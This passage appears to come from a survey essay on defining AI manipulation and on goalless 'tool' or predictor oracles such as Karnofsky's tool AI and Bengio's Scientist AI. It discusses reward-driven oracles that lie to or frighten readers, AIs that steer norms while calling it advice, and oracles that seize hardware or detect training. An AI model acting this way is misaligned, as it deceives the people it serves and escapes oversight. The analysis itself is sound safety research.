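Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four factors: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it intended to, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm.

An oracle that earns a point whenever the patient acts on its answer has an incentive to influence her with all five answers, including the warning. Some researchers accept this result and count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that, under this definition, a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises manipulates the student, and that the program would be useless if it stopped influencing the student.

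Manipulation doesn't require an incentive either. A language model can copy manipulative dialogue from the novels in its training data, and even random text could contain a manipulative sentence. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Incentives therefore matter a good deal when designing a reward rule, but they don't determine which answers to forbid.

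Intent is meant to separate influence a system plans from influence that merely happens. Carroll and colleagues report a causal definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and no alternative had higher expected utility according to its own model of the world. Suppose the oracle predicts that the patient will act on the frightening statement with probability 0.9 and on the warning with probability 0.8. If it prints the frightening statement, it intends to, but it equally intends to print the warning if it does so when the only alternative is a blank screen. A ban on intended influence therefore forbids the warning too.

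The definition is more useful if it specifies what the system must intend. Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, gives four conditions for a system to intend a result: alternative actions exist, the system can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits the system. Carroll and colleagues also find broad agreement that deceiving someone means intending them to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Together, these give a formal test for deception, in which the intended result is the reader's false belief.

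The false statement fails this test if the oracle's own estimate is 60% but it prints 90% because the patient will believe that figure and act on it. If its own estimate is 90%, it has only made a mistake. The selective statement also fails if the oracle foresees that she will conclude stopping is harmless and the oracle benefits from that belief. The frightening statement passes because she ends up with a correct belief about her chances. The warning and the recommendation also pass.

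This is close to what most people want, but Ashton's second condition would excuse an oracle that can't observe what its reader comes to believe, even if it had planned the effect perfectly. The test also requires knowing the system's world model and utility function, which nobody can read directly from a language model. A possible substitute is to change how people react and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If simulated patients ignore percentages but respond to fear, an oracle that plans its influence would switch to frightening statements. But a good doctor also adapts to patients who don't follow percentages, so adaptation alone doesn't prove manipulation.

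The argument for requiring manipulation to be covert is that people can't consent to an influence they don't notice, and may not resist it. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't, which leaves manipulation for people who don't know. The false and selective statements are covert, since neither would work if the patient knew what the oracle was doing. The frightening statement may not be covert, because the attempt to scare her is fairly obvious.

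It is harder to say what she must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. Practically nobody knows how a language model chose its words, so a broad standard would make even the warning covert. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, because the question itself prompts them to say yes.

Carroll and colleagues take a counterfactual definition of harm, the fourth ingredient, from work by Richens and others. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. If the oracle stays silent, the patient's chance of being well is 32.5%. The selective statement lowers it to 5%, and each of the other answers raises it to 60%, so a ban on harmful influence permits the lie. The calculation also assumes that recovery is all that matters to her. If she would rather have a year without nausea than a better chance of recovery,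 the selective statement helps her and the warning harms her. Somebody has to decide which of these preferences counts, and Carroll and colleagues expect such decisions to be politically contentious in any realistic setting.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have mostly asked what one person does when manipulating another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most of their accounts into three groups. The first group starts from the intuition that manipulation gets around reason.

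Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. None of the oracle's five answers works like that, because the patient considers each one and then decides. The entry raises the same objection about everyday tactics such as guilt trips and nagging, which don't completely bypass deliberation.

A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. This forbids the frightening statement, since picturing a sleepless winter gives the patient no new information. But it would also forbid graphic warnings about smoking, and perhaps dressing up for an interview, since interview clothes are weak evidence of how a candidate usually dresses. It doesn't clearly forbid the false statement, because the patient reasons correctly from the wrong figure. Treating some emotional appeals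 as rational would allow the smoking warnings, but deciding which appeals are rational is nearly the same problem as defining manipulation.

Framing is also a problem for the loose version. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10% fatality rate. An oracle has to give one of these figures, or at least put one first. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation meant to improve people's choices, argue that a framing can't be manipulative if some framing is unavoidable. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car in which passengers can't help bumping into each other. If one of them deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, the crowding doesn't excuse him. By the same reasoning, an oracle that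 has to frame its answer somehow can still do wrong by choosing the frame for its effect. The objection is then to its reason for the choice, which doesn't appear in the output.

Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery. On Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it settles on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This covers the false statement, which aims at a false belief, and the selective statement, which steers the patient's attention to less relevant facts. Whether it covers the frightening statement depends on how much fear a 95% chance of staying ill warrants. It probably warrants quite a lot, though the patient may not need the image of a sleepless winter to feel it.

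Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards Noggle's account, which is based on the manipulator's intentions, as the most significant attempted definition so far. Others hold that the belief or reason must be objectively faulty. If an oracle sincerely believes the 90% figure, it manipulates the patient under the objective account but only misinforms her under Noggle's. Another variant, drawn from Keith Dowding's conditions for fair political persuasion, would stop speakers from appealing to emotions they don't share. For a machine with no fears, this would rule out every appeal to fear, including "See a doctor today, this could be serious."

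*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential and credits it with avoiding the counterexamples that undermined its rivals, but maintains that it "fails where it matters most". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one weakness is how the account treats charm, nagging and emotional blackmail, which don't need to trick anyone. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times, for example, is nagging without hiding anything.

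Pressure accounts begin with those cases. They place manipulation between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves so much that refusing would be unreasonable. In one of the earliest accounts, by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and she takes it to keep on good terms with him. None of the oracle's five answers is like this, because the harm from stopping would come from the illness and the oracle doesn't add to it. A looser account, by Kligman and Culver, covers pressure on whatever "manipulable features" a person's motives have, and that could include the frightening statement. An oracle could also apply pressure by repeating its recommendation every morning, which a rule applied to each answer separately wouldn't cover.

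The table assumes that the oracle is rewarded when the patient acts on its answer and chooses each answer for that effect.

| Definition of manipulation | False | Selective | Frightening | Warning | Recommendation | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive or intent to influence | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Too much: useful answers go too |
| Intent to cause a false belief | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits | Too little: misses pressure and scares |
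| Covert influence | Forbids | Forbids | Only if she doesn't notice | Permits | Permits | Too little: misses open pressure |
| Harmful influence | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Permits | Too little: permits helpful lies |
| Bypassing reason completely | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Too little: forbids nothing here |
| Non-rational influence | Permits | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Both: permits lies, forbids pictures on cigarette packets |
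| Trickery | Forbids | Forbids | Only if the fear is excessive | Permits | Permits | Too little: misses nagging |
| Pressure | Permits | Permits | On looser versions | Permits | Permits | Too little: permits lies |

Several philosophers combine the last two accounts, counting influence as manipulation if it involves either trickery or pressure. This works better than either account alone, but it doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common, so it offers little guidance on a new technique that resembles neither. Noggle recently proposed that both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging, for example, acts against their better judgement, which is a mistake of choice rather than belief.

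Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. This definition closely fits a reward-driven oracle. If the oracle prints the warning only because the warning works, and would have printed a lie that worked better, it manipulates the patient even though the warning is true and relevant. A second oracle that printed the same warning because it gives her the reason she needs would not manipulate her. An output rule based only on the text can't distinguish the two oracles, so to apply Klenk's definition, the designers would have to examine how the system chooses its answers or what its training rewarded.

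Shlomo Cohen argues that "manipulation" names a cluster of cases that resemble each other to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition is possible, but thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against the worst kinds of manipulation. An approximate definition seems sensible for a law, since a court can refine the wording case by case. It is less reassuring for a system that searches for the best permitted answer, because a nearest unblocked strategy is likely to lie at the vague boundary.

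### Byrnes's argument from free will

All these definitions assume that the patient has judgement or wishes of her own, which the oracle can either serve or subvert. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that a very capable system would share this assumption. Byrnes works on the safety of hypothetical "brain-like" AI, with motives loosely modelled on human ones. He was looking for the "True Name" of manipulation, some researchers' term for a definition exact enough to hold up when a powerful system optimises against it.

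People can't predict in detail what another person will do, and Byrnes thinks they treat this unpredictability as a property of the person, a will that causes things and has no causes of its own. In his example, Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and that person presses it. People intuitively trace the press back to Bob's will and see the person who pressed the button as only his instrument. According to Byrnes, when people call something manipulation, they are tracing its causes back to somebody's will in this way.

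Everyone's will has causes. An empty stomach releases hormones that make a person want food, and yesterday's conversation affects what they want today. The better a system can model someone, the less sense it can make of a boundary between causes that are part of that person and causes that come from outside. Byrnes compares the system to someone balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks decide for themselves. The system might still know exactly how people use the word "manipulate", but Byrnes worries that the concept would play little part in its planning, because it belongs to a picture of people that the system no longer uses.

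He also thinks that people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" partly based on whether they like it. For example, people write books on how to win friends and influence people, but don't call them guides to manipulation. An AI with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation might do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards its goal while classifying every step as helpful advice.

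Commenters contested the claim that the concept of manipulation depends on free will. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a system communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give a person incorrect beliefs, which the person then acts on in a way that serves the system's preferences. Byrnes replied that free will is "the water we're swimming in" even when an example doesn't mention it. The commenter seems to be right about deception. A system with a perfect model of the reader's brain can still check whether 90% of patients recover, because that is a fact about patients. Byrnes's argument is stronger against definitions that depend on an influence being foreign to the person, and against any rule about changing what people fundamentally want.

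Max Harms, another alignment researcher, proposes a stopgap that penalises an AI for changing people's values, compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes had objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that telling someone a shop is closed changes their plan to go there but not their values. Telling them harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs, and his rule would forbid it. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection.

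The patient wants to be well and dislikes nausea both before and after each answer, so Harms's rule permits all five answers, including the lie. It needs a second rule for beliefs. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that an AI should describe the consequences of a choice as it actually predicts them, and ask permission before it changes anyone's preferences. That forbids the false statement, and also the selective one if the AI has to describe the consequences that matter to her. It is hard to specify which consequences those are, as it was for informative accuracy.

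John Wentworth offered an indirect reason to think a proper definition exists. A general intelligence presumably solves a large problem by splitting it into parts. If the process working on one part could advance its own subgoal by taking over the others, the whole system would keep losing track of what it was doing. So any capable mind must contain some form of non-manipulation among its parts, and researchers might be able to discover it. Byrnes thinks human brains manage this less neatly, by keeping the larger goal in the background while attention is on a smaller one. Wentworth pointed out that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. As he admitted, his argument doesn't establish what the definition would be.

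Others proposed tests that could apply to an oracle directly. One commenter suggested checking whether the outcome depends on who is listening. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will tailor its arguments until each person does, so an observer can predict the choice without knowing the listener. With honest advice, the choice varies with what the listener wants. But sound evidence also brings different people to the same conclusion. Nearly every patient who hears that stopping treatment cuts her chances from 60% to 5% will continue, and the test would count that as a sign that the warning was manipulative. The commenter noticed this problem and left it open.

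A commenter reconstructed a more elaborate test, with low confidence, from work by the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers all the actions it could take and the future version of the person that would result from each. It takes an action only if those future selves, who can question an AI that answers honestly, collectively approve. Suppose the oracle is considering the selective statement. The patient's possible future selves include some who read the warning instead and some who read nothing. They can ask what happened to the self who read about the nausea, learn that she stopped and stayed ill, and vote against the statement. The test might well allow the lie, though, if enough of them were grateful for it. The proposal also needs a way to weight the possible actions and combine the votes, and the commenter expected it to give garbage results for very capable systems if it relied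 only on future humans.

A third suggestion was that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence fully but have no aim about what they conclude. This suits an oracle fairly well. It permits the warning and rules out the selective statement, because that statement works only as long as the patient doesn't understand the evidence. But beliefs and decisions are hard to separate in practice. Once the patient understands the two percentages, her decision is almost settled, so an oracle that chooses which evidence to explain can still steer her.

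Some commenters would let human judgement decide what counts as manipulation. A user could tell an obedient AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. Others objected that an AI with a goal of its own could steer the user's behaviour while keeping the user from feeling manipulated. Everyone involved would then approve of conversations that an outsider would call manipulation. The reply was that an AI whose goal is to follow the instruction wouldn't look for such conversations. The two sides were then disagreeing about the AI's goals, which no definition of manipulation can settle.

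Byrnes declined to extend his conclusions to language models, saying only that they are different. His argument applies most strongly to a system that models its readers closely and has a goal it could advance by influencing them. A system without such a goal wouldn't need to find a gap in the definition.

### Wordings in force

Developers and legislators have had to write rules without a settled definition of manipulation, and some early rules were blunt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in the first edition of OpenAI's guide to how its models should act, including one headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this rule forbids the warning, because the warning changes the patient's decision to stop.

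OpenAI later replaced this with a rule about motive. When it introduced a revised edition in February 2025, OpenAI described the aim as helping users make their own best decisions while "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The rule told the model never to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and gave psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. The rule therefore depends mainly on intent. It allows the warning if the model gives it for the patient's sake, and forbids the selective statement if it serves an agenda. In other cases, OpenAI's separate honesty rules cover both the selective statement and the lie. The frightening statement is harder to classify, because a model could frighten the patient purely for her own good.

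Another rule in that edition, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is that the model must not "facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". This rule restricts what users can get the model to do to other people, so it doesn't apply to the patient's question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the whole Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI also judges whether its models comply, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) published the company's own tests for this in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

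Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on technique. Claude may change people's minds only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, which addresses the problem of the frightening statement unusually directly. "Nineteen in twenty" is accurate and relevant, while the sleepless winter is at best a guess. The constitution's honesty rules forbid creating false impressions through selective emphasis as well as telling outright lies, so they rule out both the selective statement and the false one. To catch covert influence, the constitution adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably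 gone wrong. Claude has to make these judgements itself during a conversation, although Anthropic decides in training which judgements to reinforce.

The European Union's AI Act has to define which systems are illegal, and it sets a much higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. National authorities and courts apply the article. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion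 that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

The selective statement is the only one of the five answers that the article could plausibly cover, since it leads the patient to give up a treatment that would probably have worked. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposefully deceptive and that the answer changed her decision, which is harder to show because half of patients would have stopped anyway. The false statement is deceptive too, but it makes her better off, so the article doesn't forbid it. This gap is acceptable in a law, because the law aims at the worst cases and other laws cover false advertising and medical negligence. An output rule with the same wording would let an oracle lie to its readers whenever the lie did them no significant harm.

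The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold is based on a model's capability and expected harm, and does not determine whether any single answer is manipulative. When the company judges that a model has reached the threshold, this triggers further safety measures.

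| Wording | False | Selective | Frightening | Warning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Forbids | Forbids | Only if it serves an agenda | Permits | Permits |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbids | Forbids | Permits the figure, probably not the image | Permits | Permits |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Permits, since it helps her | May forbid | Permits | Permits | Permits |
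| Google DeepMind's threshold | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

None of these wordings lets the patient judge whether she has been manipulated, although they are meant to protect her judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. Asking beforehand works best when someone can foresee the kind of influence, as with a patient who wants daily reminders to take her tablets. Asking afterwards gives weaker evidence because, as Byrnes remarks in a footnote, a successfully brainwashed person is by definition happy about it.

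## The view that an oracle needs no aim regarding its reader

A ban on manipulation has to be free of loopholes only if something is searching for them. A pocket calculator, for example, needs no such ban. Some people therefore think that the wording problem comes from imagining the oracle as an agent with wishes that its designers have to restrain. If engineers could build an oracle in which nothing prefers one reaction from the reader to another, the rule "answer the question" might not need a second clause about how to treat people.

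### A tool that displays and a user who decides

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made this argument to the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was again Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and suggests the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. One could invent a utility function to fit this behaviour, or any other, but no such function drives the program, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

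Karnofsky argued that a tool differs from an agent only in the last step of the program he had sketched for Tallinn. An agent would carry out the highest-scoring action, while a tool displays that action, its likely intermediate results, and other high-scoring actions. He calls it a category error to describe such a tool as wanting something. It can misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but he sees no reason to expect it to display the result in a deliberately deceptive way.

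Holden Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool, which reports results instead of acting on them. IBM's quiz program Watson acted as an agent when it played *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its best candidate answers with a score for each. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objected that people notice the programs that need their approval and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples show that people often prefer software that acts, but they don't rule out building a tool, and whether one can be built matters more for an output rule.

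The forum post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit of an AI that does not carry out its own plans. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, whereas a tool displays both and a person rejects the first. This protection depends on the reader's ability to recognise a bad plan.

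Some of Karnofsky's critics argued that a tool may need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is already an action. He replied that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. If more would help, it can display what it suggests collecting and why, and people can decide. This answers the worry that the system would collect data secretly. But a tool might still advise the researcher with the slow protein simulation to connect it to the university's computing cluster because that option scores best, just as a route planner recommends a toll road. Without an aim regarding its reader, the tool has no motive to deceive the researcher and isn't trying to get out, but the researcher may connect it anyway.

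### Variables copied to a screen

A commenter in the 2012 forum debate sharpened Karnofsky's argument. The commenter first imagined an oracle whose final goal was to have the relevant information on the screen, uncluttered enough for humans to read, and then removed the screen from the goal. In the second version, the system's only goal is for certain abstract variables to take certain values, and ordinary software displays those values on the screen. A program that solves 3*x* = 12 has finished when *x* is 4, and a separate routine draws the 4. The commenter added that such a system wouldn't try to preserve itself, since the solution is the same if somebody smashes the computer.

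Someone replied that the screen is part of the real world. So are the memory cells that hold *x*. The commenter answered that programmers don't build this correspondence into their software. An equation solver works with numbers and has no description of the electrons that represent them. Adding one would let the system reach its goal by tampering with its memory instead of solving the equation, a failure known as wireheading.

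If the system's score depends on what appears on the screen, unplugging the monitor lowers the score, and a capable optimiser has an incentive to prevent it. Unplugging the monitor has no effect on a score that depends only on *x*, so the reply about the real world doesn't defeat the design. The reply does point to two ways the design could fail. The designers might take the score from a physical measurement, as happened with the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals without having any model of the laboratory. Or the system might learn about computers from its data, and so come to represent its own memory and screen although no programmer described them. It could then predict how its output would affect people, but this knowledge would change the answer only if those effects also improved the score.

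The same commenter thought that reporting an answer needs no model of the listener's mind. Without one, a map can show a route, a blueprint can show a transistor, and a simulator can show why the transistor works. The commenter also thought that psychopaths choose every statement by its predicted effect on the listener, whereas honest people just share their thoughts. But honest people adapt what they say to their listeners all the time, as a good doctor does when explaining something to a patient.

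The point about maps is better. The map's designer did think about readers, for example when choosing a colour for heavy traffic, but did so once, before anyone asked for a route. The program doesn't choose a new colour for each driver to produce a particular reaction. For the patient on tablets, the equivalent would be a printed form with two blanks, one for her chance of being well if she continues and one for her chance if she stops. The oracle fills in 60% and 5%. This works when designers know in advance what kind of answer to expect, but for many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle, they don't.

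### Does answering a hard question require a goal?

Yudkowsky had argued against goalless oracles four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't feel that any goal was involved. Yet they wanted to answer, and relied on a complicated brain, a watch they had bought, and the ability to turn their head, which they learned as a baby. People overlook this when they imagine an AI that just answers. The AI has to plan what information to acquire, extract what matters from it, and pick one response from all the possible ones. Yudkowsky assumed it would also have to improve its own code. Almost every arrangement of a computer's memory produces useless answers, so something has to steer the machine towards the tiny fraction that produce good ones. He doesn't mind whether people call this a goal, but he insists that it requires powerful optimisation.

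Yudkowsky worried that a naive oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that take few resources to answer. In LessWrong's summary of his argument, an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware so that it can answer more accurately. Attaching an infinite penalty to every effect other than talking to the programmers doesn't help, because even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by a minute distance. Every option then incurs the penalty, so the rule can't be used to rank them. Yudkowsky concluded that giving an oracle the goal of answering questions and doing nothing else was a large technical problem, though he didn't conclude that it was impossible to build one.

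Yudkowsky is right that hard questions require a directed search, but such a search need not have any preference about readers. A program that solves a sudoku puzzle with fifty empty squares has more than 10⁴⁷ ways to fill them with digits, and usually only one is correct. Finding it counts as strong optimisation by Yudkowsky's measure, because correct solutions are such a tiny fraction of the possibilities. But the program scores each grid only by the number of rules it breaks, so the feelings of the person holding the puzzle can't affect which solution it finds.

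Whether a search steers people depends on what its score measures and which options it can consider. For example, the patient's oracle might have an hour of computing time. Comparing hospital records should cut the error in its estimate from ten percentage points to four, and simulating the drug should cut it to six, so it compares the records. It chooses this computation to reach a goal, but what she does after reading the answer plays no part in the choice. If the designers instead score the printed answer against her actual health a year later, and let the search consider the results of each possible printout, the flat "No" scores highest, as it did under the plain-language rules. The same kind of search then steers the patient.

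A search that can only divide an hour of computing time among calculations can't improve its accuracy by seizing more computers. But if it can also send requests over a network or ask an operator for help, it could improve its accuracy by getting more hardware. Influencing the operator then becomes a means to an accurate answer, even though the score doesn't include anything about people. So an oracle with no aim regarding its reader needs both a score that ignores the effects of its answers and a search that can't include actions in the world.

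A programmer who writes the search can check both, but nobody writes the search inside a trained neural network. Looking back after GPT-3, one forum commenter compared agency to security holes in ordinary software, which appear by default in anything complicated and are hard to keep out. The comparison is not proof by itself, but it shows why the modern version of the goalless oracle focuses on training.

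### Scientist AI

The taxonomy recorded on LessWrong includes three kinds of oracle without goals. An advisor works out what people ought to do, a question-answerer responds to a particular question, and a predictor uses a body of data to give probabilities for future data. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closest to a predictor.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and the means to act. They want to keep the intelligence, leave out the goals, and limit the system's actions to computing probabilities. They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers counted one class twice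 as heavily.

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories of what causes what, and an inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates the probability of *Y* given *X*. Each theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be stated, with every extra bit of length halving its initial weight. Bengio and colleagues argue that theories with a hidden agenda will therefore get less weight, since the agenda takes extra bits and probably makes the predictions worse. They say this needs more research.

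In 2026, Bengio and colleagues stated the training target exactly:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *P*₀ is the prior, the probabilities the system starts from, and *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* observations. A neural network learns to approximate the target, which is the probability that statement *y* is true given *x* and *D*ₙ. The query, the prior and the data determine a single correct value for this probability, so a reader's reaction cannot change it.

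Most of the available data is text by people who had aims, and a network that learns to continue such text may imitate those aims. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite most sources as records of who claimed what. Suppose someone writes in a pamphlet that patients can safely stop their tablets once they feel better. The dataset would record only that the pamphlet contains this claim. One hypothesis about why it was written is that the claim is true, and another is that the publisher was selling a rival remedy. A doctor can then ask how probable it is that patients can safely stop, rather than how probable it is that someone would write so in a pamphlet.

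Under the second requirement, consequence invariance, training must not reward or select a version of the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers couldn't even choose between two saved versions by checking which had been more accurate since its release, because a version whose forecasts were self-fulfilling might win. People can still add a forecast's observed effects to the dataset for a new training run as ordinary observations. If the dataset also records that people had read the forecast, the next predictor might be able to separate the forecast's influence from everything else.

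### When several forecasts would come true

An accurate predictor may still have several accurate answers to choose from. In the earlier example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run, an announcement of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove exactly right. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among such self-fulfilling forecasts. They proposed asking it what would happen if someone deleted its answer at once, much as a counterfactual oracle predicts the case in which its answer is erased. The system would also keep no memory between queries, which would make it harder to pursue a plan across them.

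Bengio and colleagues add that each query must have a single correct answer, because any freedom to choose could let a hidden goal influence the output. A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct answer. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* is impossible, that is zero divided by zero, and every answer fits equally well. They would reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

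The 2026 version makes publication part of the question. If the question is how likely a bank run is when the newspaper announces 10%, the answer is 10%. For an announcement of 50% the answer is 47.6%, and for 90% it is 90%. Each question has one answer, and the predictor doesn't choose which forecast to publish. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, chooses among the forecasts that would prove right, using criteria that people can read and audit. For the bank, a sensible criterion would be least harm, which selects 10%. If no forecast would prove exactly right, the scaffold can publish one that comes close.

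This is an improvement on an oracle that chooses which self-fulfilling prediction to make, but the design still includes a preference about readers. Somebody has written into the scaffold that depositors should stay calm, and the newspaper announces 10% partly because of what people will do when they read it. Some definitions would count that as manipulation, though an auditor can at least find the line of code responsible.

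### A safety argument without a finished system

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by how badly they miss the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on both quantities being small.

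Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because the harms they have in mind would require many false reassurances that fit together across many queries, and few predictors would produce such a pattern by accident. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal about consequences. These arguments are reasonable, but a critic can fairly object that the conclusion depends on two quantities that nobody knows how to quantify. A network might also contain an optimiser that gives coherent explanations and slants the few answers that matter most for safety. Bengio and colleagues expect their bound to cover that case too, but acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

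The bound measures danger by what the dataset and prior imply, so even a perfectly honest predictor will underestimate a hazard if the data contain too little about it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that people build on the system.

Much of the system doesn't exist yet. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero needs to train and evaluate core components at scale.

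The claim that a trained Scientist AI would answer without any aim regarding its reader still rests on theory, because LawZero's list of research includes no such system. The list contains the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and an experiment that tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it to identify the sentence. The models did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that models might use such a signal to detect when they are in training, which is a concern for any safety method that depends on training.

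### The query, the wording and the person who acts

Suppose the predictor works perfectly, and the patient who has decided to stop her tablets asks, "Will I be well in a year?" Somebody has to define "well" and decide which conditions the prediction should assume. The predictor could correctly answer 60% if she continues, 5% if she stops, or 32.5% given only that she has decided to stop. The last is the most literal answer to her question but the least useful, because it hides the choice she still has.

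The scaffold's output rule is also hard to word. A scaffold that displays whatever is probably true would display the selective statement about her nausea, which is true. Deciding which true statements to show, and in what order, raises the problem of informative accuracy again.

The 2026 design includes a guardrail against this. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. Suppose the harm is that the patient is still ill in a year. If she hears nothing, the probability is 67.5%. The sentence about nausea raises it to 95%, which multiplies the odds by about nine, while a plain warning lowers it to 40%. A guardrail with a suitable threshold would block the sentence about nausea and release the warning. It would also release the false claim that nine in ten patients recover, because that claim also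 persuades her to continue, but a scaffold that uses the predictor to check each statement's truth would catch it. Together, the two checks do about as well as the best definitions of manipulation without having to define it. They do so only because someone specified that staying ill was the harm, and a ban on harmful influence requires the same decision.

The last question is who acts on the answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having another program carry out the replies. They propose using a second copy of the system to refuse requests that look too dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a more ordinary arrangement, in which an automated agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a deployment layer compares the forecasts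 with fixed safety thresholds before permitting the installation. Karnofsky's safeguard was a user who looks at the plan before anything happens, but in this arrangement the decision belongs to whoever set the thresholds, who may never see the patch.

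## Do systems rewarded for their answers learn to influence readers?

Bengio and colleagues work hard to keep readers' reactions out of training. This effort makes sense only if ordinary training, which includes those reactions, teaches systems to influence people. If it does, the output rule has to prevent behaviour that the reward keeps encouraging. Otherwise, a loosely worded rule may be good enough, because training won't push systems to exploit its gaps.

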